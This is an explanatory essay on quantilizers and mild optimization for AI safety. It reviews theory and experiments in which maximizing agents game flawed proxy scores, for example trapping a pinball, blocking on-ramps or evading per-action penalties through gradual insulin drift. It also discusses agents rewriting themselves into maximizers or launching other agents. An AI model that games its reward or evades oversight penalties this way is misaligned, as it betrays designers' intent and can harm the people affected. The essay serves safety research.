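- While it is drawing, the value function has no effect on which predictions become active, what the agent attends to or when a draw ends. If the agent could abandon an unrewarding prediction halfway, that would already be a form of selection.
- The sampler finishes the whole batch before the scorer evaluates any of it, so that good scores cannot steer later draws.
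- Fixed code that the agent's learning cannot change ranks the plans and makes the random pick.

Predictions about other people may be easier to protect from the influence of reward predictions than the agent's own plans. Byrnes places that influence in the frontal lobe, which handles plans and actions, and not in the areas that process what someone sees and hears. I conjecture that a forecast of what a caregiver will do might therefore be fairly neutral until the agent turns it into a plan. But the human model may work less well without reward-guided thinking, which the designers are trying to keep out, because predicting how an expert would solve a hard problem may require it.

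If the designers knew the bias exactly, they could undo it by weighting the candidates. In the sedation example, they would divide each candidate's weight by 2.7 for every point of its score, and the weighted frequencies would match D again. But they would need a larger batch, because the 6% of draws that are the blanket would have to represent 75% of human behavior.

The designers could also look for a bias by comparing the sampler's output with records of real caregivers. A fall from 75% to 6% would show up within a few dozen draws. A bias that affected only rare plans would be much harder to find. To notice that the sampler was producing a plan once in 10,000 draws when people choose it once in a million times, they would need tens of thousands of draws and millions of records.

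### Motor commands, thoughts and plans

The procedure above selects among plans, but a brain-like agent makes choices at every level, from moving a finger to deciding how to spend the day. Selecting at a finer level gives the agent more control over the result and weakens the guarantee.

Suppose sedating the man takes 20 small steps, such as going to the kitchen and opening the medicine cabinet, and at each point half of all caregivers would take the next step toward sedation. The chance that a caregiver takes all 20 is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.5, and the step toward sedation always has the higher score, it discards the alternatives every time and sedates the man with certainty. Each selection only doubles the probability of one step, but together the 20 selections make the whole sequence about a million times as likely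 as it was under D.

With T steps, the factor can reach (1/q)ᵀ. To keep it at 100 over 20 steps, the agent would have to use q = 0.79 at each step and discard only the worst fifth of its options. Over 1,000 motor commands, the agent could discard only the worst 0.5%, which would leave it close to pure imitation.

Selecting among thoughts has the same problem, since a plan may take hundreds of them. It also lacks a trusted source, because designers can record what caregivers do but have no comparable record of what they think. Designers therefore could not tell whether a train of thought was normal for a person.

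Selecting whole plans is safer because the factor of 1/q then applies only once, to the entire plan. This holds only if the agent carries out the plan without further selection. If it can drop a plan partway and draw a new batch whenever its prospects look worse, each start is another chance to begin a harmful plan. With up to five starts in the same situation, the upper limit on the chance of beginning such a plan is five times as high.

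A day of caregiving still involves many plans, and one plan can change the situation in which the agent makes the next one. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One plan might move the man's bed to a room near the medicine cabinet, and another might send his visitors home. Each could be fairly common among caregivers, but hardly any caregiver would carry out the whole series.

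### Selecting whole policies

The agent could avoid this compounding by selecting a policy once and following it all year. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The human model would predict how different caregivers would handle the entire year, and the agent would follow one of the best 1% of these policies. No course of events over the year could then be more than 100 times as likely as under D.

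Such a policy would be only slightly better than an average caregiver's, because good and bad decisions largely cancel out over a year. Suppose the work consists of 100 independent decisions whose scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Selecting the best 1% at each decision raises the average score by about 2.7σ per decision, while selecting the best 1% of complete sequences raises it by only 0.27σ. Selecting complete sequences therefore gives a tenth of the improvement, but it replaces a possible factor of 100¹⁰⁰ with a factor of 100.

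Kosoy found a compromise in 2018 by assuming more about the hidden cost. She modeled the agent's world as a finite Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states and fixed probabilities of moving from one to another after each action. She assumed that the proxy score and the hidden cost both depend on which states the agent passes through, and not on the order. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with the near future usually counting for more, and let Z_D(s) be the share for the people it imitates. If k is again the average hidden cost of human behavior, then the guaranteed performance of a policy is

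E_π[U] − k × max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_D(s).

Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it maximizes this quantity. The formula is the earlier guarantee, E_Q[U] − k/q, with 1/q replaced by the largest ratio, across states, of time spent in a state under the policy to time spent there under human behavior. This removes the compounding problem because a state counts the same however the agent reached it. If the man is sedated 0.1% of the time under human caregivers and would be sedated half the time under some policy, the ratio is 500 and the formula subtracts at least 500k, even if the agent gets there through 20 innocent steps.

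A quantilal policy can always depend on just the current state and the time, or on the state alone if the agent discounts the future at a constant rate. Unlike a maximizer's policy, it generally has to include some randomness. Kosoy also showed that a computer can approximate it in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then proved that the exact policy can be computed in polynomial time too, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

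These results apply to a world whose states and probabilities the agent already knows. They also require harm to depend only on the current state. A second dose of a drug may be dangerous only because of the first, so the state would have to record every earlier dose. With many such facts to record, there are soon too many states to list. The seven-step procedure would also no longer work, because the agent cannot reach an arbitrary mixture of states by drawing plans and keeping the best. It has to calculate the policy instead. Kosoy left worlds that are unknown, partly hidden or continuous for later work.

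She has also suggested quantilizing over short periods. The baseline is the policy of the user the AI is helping, and the score is the user's estimate, at the end of the period, of the chance of eventual success. The danger is corruption, in which the AI's actions make these estimates untrustworthy, for example by manipulating the user. If the user's own behavior would lead to corruption in one period in 100,000, an AI with q = 0.01 would cause it in at most one in 1,000.

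Over 20 such periods the limit adds up to 2%, provided each period begins in a situation where the user's own behavior would be just as safe. This condition fails in the 20-step example, because each selection brings the agent to a point where people are more likely to go on to sedation. By the last step, half of them would. Kosoy offered short-term quantilization as a proof that an AI can safely improve on the user, not as a design. The AI she had in mind would maximize expected utility under a constraint against making things worse, and might do better than a quantilizer.

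### Byrnes's vetoes

Under Byrnes's conservatism, a plan is only as attractive as its least attractive part. His example is the trolley problem, in which someone can save several lives by taking an action that kills one person. The thought of saving lives has a very high reward prediction, and the thought of causing a death has a very low one. Averaging the two predictions might favor acting, but the conservative rule rejects the plan.

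Byrnes also proposed a circuit that detects when one plan combines strongly positive and strongly negative predictions. The AGI would then pause while its operators suppressed each side of the conflict in turn and looked at the resulting thought. They would store their preferred result as a lasting change to the AGI's reward predictions. All of this assumes that the AGI starts out with broadly good values.

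A veto can stop the agent from sedating the man even if many caregivers do it, but only if the agent has learned to dislike drugging people without their consent. The veto doesn't limit how hard the agent searches. If the agent looks for the plan whose worst part is least bad, it may find one whose parts all look acceptable only because of errors in its values.

Designers could combine vetoes with quantilization, but the order matters. If the agent removed all vetoed plans and then took the top 1% of the rest, vetoing 90% of plans could make a remaining plan 1,000 times as likely as it was among people. Ranking vetoed plans last and keeping the top 1% of the original batch would be safer, because it would keep the limit at 100 times. If the top 1% still contained vetoed plans, the agent would do nothing whenever it picked one. The limit would not cover harm from inaction, though, because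 the agent might do nothing far more often than a caregiver would.

An agent with too many vetoes might hardly ever act. If a harmless plan has 20 parts and each part has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, the agent has about a 64% chance of rejecting the plan. Byrnes expects that programmers whose AGI did nothing useful would make it less and less conservative until it did, and doubts that the remaining caution would be enough.

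On his account, scoring plans might also change the agent's values. He speculates that when people hold a good and a bad thing in mind together, their feelings about the two move closer. Picturing Hitler being kind to his dog may make someone think slightly better of Hitler, or slightly worse of dog lovers. If a brain-like agent worked this way, considering hundreds of plans that combine a warm, quiet man with a sedative might weaken its aversion to sedation. Designers could prevent this by freezing the value function until the agent had scored the whole batch.

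### Training a quantilizer

All these designs select when the agent decides. Designers might instead train an agent to produce the selected behavior directly, so that one draw is enough. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a training method for language models that comes close to this. The method replaces an answer's reward with its quantile, the fraction of the original model's answers that score no higher, and applies a KL penalty of strength β. In the ideal solution, only the top 23% of answers become more likely when β is 0.1, the top 5% when β is 0.01, and the top 1% when β is 0.001.

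This ideal solution limits how much more likely any answer can become, with nearly the same cap as a quantilizer. It multiplies the original probability of an answer at quantile u by a factor proportional to e^(u/β). Since u is at most 1, the largest factor after rescaling is about 1/β. With β = 0.01, no answer becomes more than about 100 times as likely, and the average answer is at the 99th percentile, while a quantilizer with the same cap averages 99.5. An ordinary reward with a KL penalty gives no such cap.

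However, the cap is guaranteed only for the exact solution, which training approximates. An approximation can be good for nearly all answers and still make a rare, harmful one thousands of times too likely, with almost no change in the training score. In a brain-like agent, training would also remove the separation between sampler and scorer. Reward would shape the policy itself, so the agent would no longer contain an unmodified sampler that designers could compare with human behavior.

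In 2026, the research organization Forethought hosted a discussion of a proposal to make AIs risk-averse, so that they would prefer a safe reward to a rebellion that might fail. A reader asked whether the proposal's authors knew of Taylor's quantilizers. One of them replied that quantilization is a cool idea, but that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

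## What happened when such agents were tested?

No one has tested a quantilizer in a brain-like AGI, because no such AGI exists, so all the evidence comes from simpler or different systems. The proposal assumes that an agent can learn a usable model of human behavior, that selecting from this model gives better results than imitating people, and that it leads to less gaming of a flawed score than maximizing. Experiments support each assumption in some setting. But the most capable agents built on human models played games in which the score was the real goal, so there was no flawed score to game, and most tests with flawed scores did not use a learned model of people. Only Carey tested all three assumptions together, in three small games, with mixed results.

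### A grid with one false reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues ran an early direct test in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles and receives a reward at every step. The grid has one, two or four goal tiles, which give a reward of 0.9, while ordinary tiles give 0.1. One other tile shows a reward of 1, but its true reward is 0.

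The quantilizer explores until it has visited every tile. It then picks a tile at random from those that show a reward above a threshold, and stays there. Everitt and colleagues compared it with two ordinary reinforcement learners. Q-learning estimates the value of each move and nearly always takes the one with the highest estimate, while its softmax variant chooses at random but favors moves with higher estimates. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

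| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning settled on the false tile. If the quantilizer chose evenly among the false tile and the goal tiles, it would average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. Its results were close to these averages with two and four goal tiles, but lower with one. In the one-goal case, at the highest threshold, the agent spent nearly all its time on the false tile. It is unclear why.

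Rewards also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Because the quantilizer stays on the tile it picks, each run ends with a reward of either about 0.9 or about zero. Quantilizing made the near-zero outcome less likely but did not raise the reward in the runs where it happened.

The softmax agent also chose at random but still failed. Everitt and colleagues explain this with an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a falsely rewarded one. An agent that randomizes over actions will almost always end up in the falsely rewarded state, while one that randomizes over the two states has an even chance of reaching the good one. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies can fail in the same way, since most of them may get their reward from the falsely rewarded state. A human base distribution would avoid this problem as long as people rarely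 exploited that state.

The experiment supports the claim that quantilizing reduces gaming. But it involved no model of people, since the base distribution treated all tiles alike. The agent could also inspect every option before choosing, which is impossible outside a very small world.

### Three games with human demonstrations

In 2019, Carey tested quantilization using human play in three existing computer games, altered so that the agent's score (the proxy score) differed from the real aim. Carey trained a quantilizer, an imitator and a maximizer on each game. To build the quantilizer, Carey ranked recorded human games by proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them.

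| Game | Human games recorded | Proxy score | Real aim | What the maximizer did | Quantilizer compared with imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Keep going and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
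| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

In all three games, the maximizers gamed the score and the quantilizers did better than them by the real measure. But plain imitation did better still in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. If imitation is already safe, a quantilizer is useful only when it improves on imitation, and it clearly did so only in Hopper.

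Quantilization worked as intended in Hopper. Human games with more forward lean also tended to go better, so selecting for lean picked out good play. The maximizer leaned in a way that people had not, and fell over.

The one clear success came at q = 0.01, which is outside the range of 0.125 to 0.5 given in Carey's text. The caption to the results, however, lists q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

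Theory guaranteed the quantilizer's performance only in Video Pinball, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score, but the practical result was still disappointing. Carey points out that the quantilizer learned from a sample of human games rather than the full base distribution, and that the network only approximated the games it was supposed to imitate. A shortage of data probably made both problems worse. The top 1% of the recorded games would be about 38 in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, and four games are very few for learning to play from the screen.

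Carey also reports that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned world model. Their proxy score for a plan was the performance that the world model predicted. Their system is closer to a brain-like agent than Carey's own networks, which learned to imitate people without a world model.

### Human-like planning in Diplomacy

Later work combined much better human models with planning in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Players write down their moves in secret and reveal them together. In the version used here, they can't talk, but they still have to cooperate to do well. Each unit has about 26 possible orders on average, so a player with ten units has roughly 140 trillion possible combinations.

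Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, reduced this number by using a network trained to imitate human players. On each turn, their agent worked as follows.

1. The imitation network proposed up to 30 likely moves for each player.
2. A second network, trained on human games, estimated how well each combination of moves would turn out.
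3. The agent repeatedly simulated the turn and adjusted the probability of each move, with a KL penalty for departing from human play.

If the simulation runs long enough, the probability of a move a becomes proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is its predicted probability among people, Q(a) is its expected score, and λ sets the strength of the pull toward human play. Suppose scores are shares of the total, from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.1, an advantage of ten percentage points makes a move about 2.7 times as likely relative to the alternatives.

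At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as high against copies of that network. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than the same search without a human penalty and also predicted human moves more accurately. In games among a varied pool of eight programs, the agent with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% of the score, compared with 7.9% for pure imitation. Each of seven equal players would average 14.3%.

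Jacob and colleagues found a similar benefit in chess and Go, where imitation often produces players weaker than the people imitated. They attribute this to planning, since strong players look ahead and a network that picks a move immediately doesn't. In chess, adding a short search raised the best imitation model's accuracy in predicting strong players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, it raised accuracy on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some search settings, the model won more than 90% of games against the original network and still predicted people's moves better. A brain-like agent may therefore need to model people's planning as well as their habits to get a good base distribution.

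In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called Diplodocus by having it play against itself, with a penalty for departing from human play. They tested two versions of it and two other agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the machine.

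The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the score and ranked first and third by Elo, a rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents. The best-ranked person averaged 25% over 13 games. These results show expert-level play, but the agents' averages had standard errors of about four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

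An agent called DORA, trained without any human data, had an average score of 13% in seven-player Diplomacy and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. It had earlier been superhuman at a two-player version. In the seven-player game, an agent has to cooperate with people who have their own habits, and a model of those habits helps. Some of the benefit of human-like play therefore comes from the need to cooperate, and that part might disappear in a solitary task such as proving a theorem.

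Diplodocus acted much more like a maximizer than a quantilizer would. After the opening turn, it chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. By the formula above, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point could multiply a move's odds against an alternative by about 22,000. Its candidate moves also came from the network trained by self-play, so they didn't necessarily include the most common human moves. The quantilizer's limit on hidden cost doesn't apply to such an agent.

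These experiments give good evidence that an agent with a learned human model can play much better than one that only imitates people, and perhaps better than most people. They give no evidence about whether such agents would game their objective, because a high score in Diplomacy is what the designers wanted.

### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4's overall design is closer to a brain-like agent's. It has a learned world model, a reward model and a value function, although its artificial neural networks are unlike anything in Byrnes's account of the brain. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Google DeepMind researchers Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it in three stages to play Minecraft, using 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

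1. The world model learned to predict the next image on the screen from earlier images and the players' keyboard and mouse actions.
2. The agent learned to imitate what players did while working on a given task, and to predict when they would complete it.
3. The agent practiced inside the world model, without access to the real game. Reinforcement learning favored actions that turned out better than expected, with a KL penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the imitating policy.

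The penalty had a weight of 0.3. Hafner and colleagues chose its form to keep the agent within "the space of reasonable behaviors", which is also the purpose of a quantilizer's base distribution. They then tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games, which it started with nothing.

| Item obtained | Imitation without a world model | Imitation built on the world model | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
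| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The difference between the first two columns matters most for the proposal. An agent that had first learned to predict the game imitated people far better than a simpler imitator that had not. Part of the improvement may come from extra data, since the world model learned from all the recordings and the simpler imitator from a selected part. Still, the result is direct evidence that a predictive world model can be a good foundation for a human model, at least when the recordings include people's actions in a form the agent can use.

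Practice inside the world model then improved on imitation, especially for the hardest items. It also cut the average time to make an iron pickaxe, in successful attempts, from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Dreamer 4 was still well short of human ability, finding a diamond in only seven of its 1,000 hour-long games. Experienced players take about 20 minutes on average to find one.

Two design details resemble the separation of sampler and scorer described earlier. The researchers prevented information about the current task from feeding back into the world model's predictions, so these depended on what the agent did and not on what it was trying to achieve. They also trained the world model on ordinary stretches of play, without the extra examples of success they used to teach the agent, because those examples might have taught the world model to predict success too often.

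A quantilizer could in principle do better with the same imitator. If 16.9% of attempts produce an iron pickaxe, the best of six attempts should produce one about 67% of the time, and no course of play would become more than six times as likely. But the agent would have to predict how each attempt would end before choosing one. The world model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds of play, and a successful attempt takes many minutes. Current world models of this kind can't be used to choose among such long plans.

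Dreamer 4 instead adjusts each of its 20 actions per second, so small departures can add up even with the penalty. If each action contributed only 0.001 to the KL divergence, the 24,000 actions in 20 minutes would contribute 24, compared with about 4.6 for a quantilizer that selected one whole plan with q = 0.01. Hafner and colleagues did not report results for a version without the penalty, so their results don't measure how much it helped. They also did not test whether the penalty prevents the agent from gaming its reward, because the agent was rewarded for game events it was meant to bring about.

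### Limits on departure from a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested directly for gaming. They trained agents on flawed proxy scores, with and without a penalty for departing from a base policy, and measured how well the agents did by the true standard. In each of the five tasks, the proxy score was a reasonable guide to good performance as long as the agent followed the base policy.

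In the traffic task, the agent controlled a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The proxy was the average speed of all cars, and the real aim was to shorten journeys. When an agent maximized speed, its cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving, and drivers on the ramps were stuck. In a simulated pandemic, the proxy left out the political damage some decisions would cause. In a simulation of patients with diabetes, the proxy gave more weight to the price of insulin than to the patients' health. A robot that waters tomatoes could raise its score by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered. The fifth task used a small reward model to train a language model and a larger, more reliable reward model to judge the results.

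The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, so negative numbers closer to zero are better. Figures for traffic and diabetes are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on situations and actions (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
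| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its base policy. A penalty on actions, the kind developers commonly use for language models, prevented the collapse but gave no real improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes tasks.

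In the diabetes task, for example, an agent can give slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, so that every action looks normal, and gradually push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The more effective penalty compares how often the agent and the base policy reach each combination of situation and action. With this penalty, the agent achieved more than 80% of the possible improvement in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. For the language model, each answer counts as a single action, so the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent and only the χ² measure makes a difference.

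This experimental result supports Kosoy's idea of limiting how much more often an agent reaches a situation than people do. Kosoy's formula uses the largest ratio between the two frequencies, while the χ² divergence is the average ratio, minus one. To estimate the divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's behavior from the base policy's, and reduced the agent's reward when the two were easy to tell apart.

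They also proved a guarantee that applies to quantilizers. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let G be the rise in the average proxy score, measured in standard deviations. A quantilizer's χ² divergence is 1/q − 1 if there are no ties, so its true performance cannot fall below that of the base policy as long as

G ≥ √((1 − r²)(1/q − 1)).

If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, this requires a correlation of at least 0.60 for q = 0.5, 0.81 for q = 0.1 and 0.96 for q = 0.01. If a score's correlation with what the designers want is 0.9, the guarantee therefore holds when the agent keeps the top 10% of actions, but not when it keeps only the top 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so stronger selection might still do well without the guarantee.

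The results in the table use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it required the true reward, which designers wouldn't normally have, though the penalty on situations worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalty on actions. The base policies also fall short of a full human model. The traffic policy came from a common model of how people drive, and the language model's base policy was an earlier version of that model. The experiments are strong evidence that staying close to a trusted policy reduces gaming, but they don't show that an agent could learn such a policy by predicting people.

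### Best-of-n sampling with flawed reward models

Best-of-n sampling is a closer test of quantilizing in large models, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as it would be without the selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a pattern reported in 2023, in which the quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls as n increases.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, which proved that the true reward can change direction at most once, compares the fall to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and the top-scoring answer in a large batch is often one that the reward model overrated. This overrating alone need not make quality fall. If the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, then on average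 half of the winner's apparent advantage is real, no matter how large the batch is. Quality falls only if the very highest scores come mostly from errors.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also covers the case in which true quality first falls and then rises as selection gets stronger. Designers who started with light selection and watched the results might then give up too early. The paper proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding the best amount of selection, and reports that tuned methods did much better than ordinary best-of-n. But HedgeTune needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, so designers can't use it unless they can measure what they want in at least some cases.

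The paper also tested two softer ways of selecting. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores, so it still makes no answer more than n times as likely. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and takes the best. If it makes ten draws on average, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely, the same limit as with exactly ten draws. Either method could replace a quantilizer's sharp cutoff and keep its guarantee.

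Better scoring also helps, but *From Curiosity to Caution* cites a 2023 finding that combining several reward models reduces gaming without eliminating it. The paper's own method leaves the reward model unchanged and makes the selection more pessimistic by giving doubtful scores less weight. It uses techniques that researchers developed to make agents curious about unfamiliar situations.

Unlike the Diplomacy and Minecraft experiments, this work tests selection by a flawed score. It shows that limiting each answer to n times its original frequency doesn't guarantee an improvement. But the answers come from language models, and the work measures their average quality, which is little evidence about rare disasters. Even with n = 100, an experiment would need tens of thousands of selections to have a good chance of seeing an answer that the original model gives one time in a million.

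## Can a quantilizer build a maximizer, or already contain one?

A quantilizer can build a maximizer, because starting one may be a single ordinary action that scores well. If the limit on hidden cost covers whole plans and their consequences, plans that create a harmful maximizer can be at most 1/q times as common as they are among human plans. This limit is less reassuring now that more people can launch AI agents. A maximizer might also arise inside the agent. Reward influences what a brain-like agent thinks about, so the thinking behind its predictions and scores may itself be directed at a goal. The limit still holds if that thinking distorts only the scores, but fails if it influences the sampler.

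### From satisficers to quantilizers

The worry is older than quantilizers. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered a satisficer that is content once its expected score reaches a threshold. He argued that such an agent has an easy way to get there, which is to turn itself into a maximizer:

E[U, if a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists].

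Unless others punish agents for being maximizers, a satisficer can expect to score at least as well by becoming one, because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected score, which a satisficer sometimes passes up. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting its code to maximize is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to reach its threshold.

A reader gave an example in which Sally, a satisficer, can reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer. She needs an expected prize of 9 paperclips. On a game show, a coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a round where she can take 9 or hold out for 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. If she becomes a maximizer, she will hold out for 10, which raises her expected prize to 9.

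Another reader thought a satisficer was more likely to build a maximizing helper, which might keep gathering resources after the satisficer had reached its threshold. A third objected that the problem disappears if the score stops rising at the threshold. Armstrong replied that an agent with such a score is already a maximizer with a bounded goal.

*Mild optimization*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the flaw as a lack of reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it keeps its way of making decisions when it modifies itself or builds other agents. A satisficer approves of building another satisficer, but may also approve of building a maximizer. The article compares this to a clever person who wants a job done without much effort and finds it easiest to build an AGI to do it. It argues that starting a second, hard-optimizing AGI should not count as mild,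 however little work it takes.

According to *Mild optimization*, a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer". *Embedded Agency* disagrees, saying that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

Much of this disagreement comes from whether the agent samples outcomes or human actions. *Mild optimization* describes a quantilizer over outcomes, which starts from what would happen if it did nothing and aims for a random outcome among the best 1%. That agent avoids narrowing the future too far, so it should avoid building a powerful maximizer, which would narrow the future drastically no matter who built it. A quantilizer over human actions has no such restriction. Typing the command that starts a maximizer is one of those actions, and by Armstrong's inequality it should score well. The only thing that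 makes the agent less likely to choose it is that people rarely do.

### Counting what a plan builds

Rarity may be enough. A participant in an online discussion of mild optimizers argued that a quantilizer is reflectively stable as long as its proxy score is accurate on average under the base distribution. Let V be the true value of a policy and U its proxy score, both between 0 and 1, and suppose that

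E_D[|U − V|] ≤ ε.

Suppose each policy that builds a harmful optimizer scores 0.95 but is really worth 0.05. Each has an error of 0.9, so their total probability under D can be at most ε/0.9; otherwise the average error would exceed ε. Selection multiplies this probability by at most 1/q. With ε = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the agent has at most a 1.1% chance of choosing such a policy. The same bound applies whether the agent does the harm itself or builds a machine that does it, because V includes the consequences of both.

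The argument applies directly to an agent that chooses a policy once and then follows it. It also holds if the agent chooses action by action, as long as it draws each action from the selected distribution over whole policies, given what it has done so far. Ranking again at every step would bring back the compounding described earlier.

The participant acknowledged that most of the difficulty is in the assumption about average error. Estimating that average by experiment would require running the trusted agent many times, including through its most dangerous behavior. A record of human behavior already exists, but an AI system that someone started last month may still be affecting the world, so the record of its consequences is incomplete.

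The reply also depends on which actions D contains. Another participant imagined D as human behavior through a particular user interface. People are not quantilizers, so a record of their behavior contains no examples of anyone switching off their own quantilization. Someone operating the agent might still edit its code unless the designers keep that code out of reach. People also build other agents. If they build maximizers and quantilizers equally often, the agent has no reason to prefer the quantilizer, and its score will probably favor the maximizer.

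The reply therefore establishes a limit on harm, which is weaker than reflective stability. A quantilizer might often build harmless maximizers, such as a program that finds the shortest route to the pharmacy. It might even replace itself with a maximizer if people commonly did the equivalent and it usually turned out well.

The participant who made the argument suspected that a simple base distribution would not separate policies that create optimizers from those that don't, so policies that create optimizers would dominate the very top of the ranking. The suggested remedy was to draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and policies, and to assume a worse outcome whenever a plan crosses one. But an agent that treats unfamiliar situations as bad has a reason to stop people from creating them.

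### How often people launch agents

Suppose one human plan in a thousand involves launching an open-ended AI agent. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then choose such a plan up to 10% of the time. It reaches that limit if all these plans score in the top 1%, which is plausible because an open-ended agent can keep raising the score long after a person would have stopped.

When Taylor published her paper in 2015, very few people could have launched a capable autonomous agent. By late 2026, language-model agents can do a day's skilled software work, and starting one can be as simple as typing a request. An AI agent is of little use to someone fetching a blanket, but someone working at a computer may delegate most of the job to one. This is awkward for the proposal, because predictions of people are also easiest to turn into actions at a keyboard.

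The limit on harm depends on how often human launches end badly, so a high rate of launches is not dangerous in itself. These invented figures for q = 0.01 illustrate this.

| Human plans that launch an agent | Launches that end in disaster | Quantilizer launches an agent, at most | Quantilizer causes disaster this way, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
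| 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 | No limit | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | No limit | 1 in 20 |

In the second row, the quantilizer might launch an agent every time. But it would still choose from the top fifth of human launches, so disaster could be at most five times as common as it is among all human launches.

The second column is the hardest to fill in, and it changes over time. The command that started a weak agent last year may start a much stronger one today, while the human model still assigns it the same probability. People also monitor the agents they start, and shut down those that go wrong. That supervision protects the quantilizer only if the sampled plan includes it and the agent carries it out.

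Designers could remove launches from the base distribution. If launches make up one plan in 20, removing them before selection raises the limit on other harms only from 100 to about 105 times the human average. Recognizing a launch is harder. *Mild optimization* points out that even a thermostat forces part of the world toward a chosen state, and that many steps in ordinary reasoning could just as easily involve choosing the best option as a good one. A filter that blocked every plan containing some optimization would leave the agent very few plans to choose from.

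### Recursive quantilization

Another approach also quantilizes the choice of successor systems. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, first proposed recursive quantilization in 2018. He started from the problem that nobody knows which base distribution is safe. An AI could learn one, but learning is a search that can exploit errors or turn up a harmful optimizer. Demski therefore suggested quantilizing that search, which requires another safe distribution, and so on.

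Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* formalizes this. Its candidates are question-answering systems that can each solve problems, judge other systems and propose a safe distribution of systems to sample from.

1. People supply the first base distribution over these systems and a first method of scoring them. Their feedback includes examples of systems whose code or reasoning looks unsafe.
2. Quantilizing with these produces a new distribution, which should contain better systems.
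3. Two systems drawn independently from it supply the next scoring method and the next base distribution.
4. The process repeats until another round changes nothing.

Because the draws are independent, no system judges itself. The hope is that as the candidates improve, the judges also get better at rejecting systems that would create harmful optimizers.

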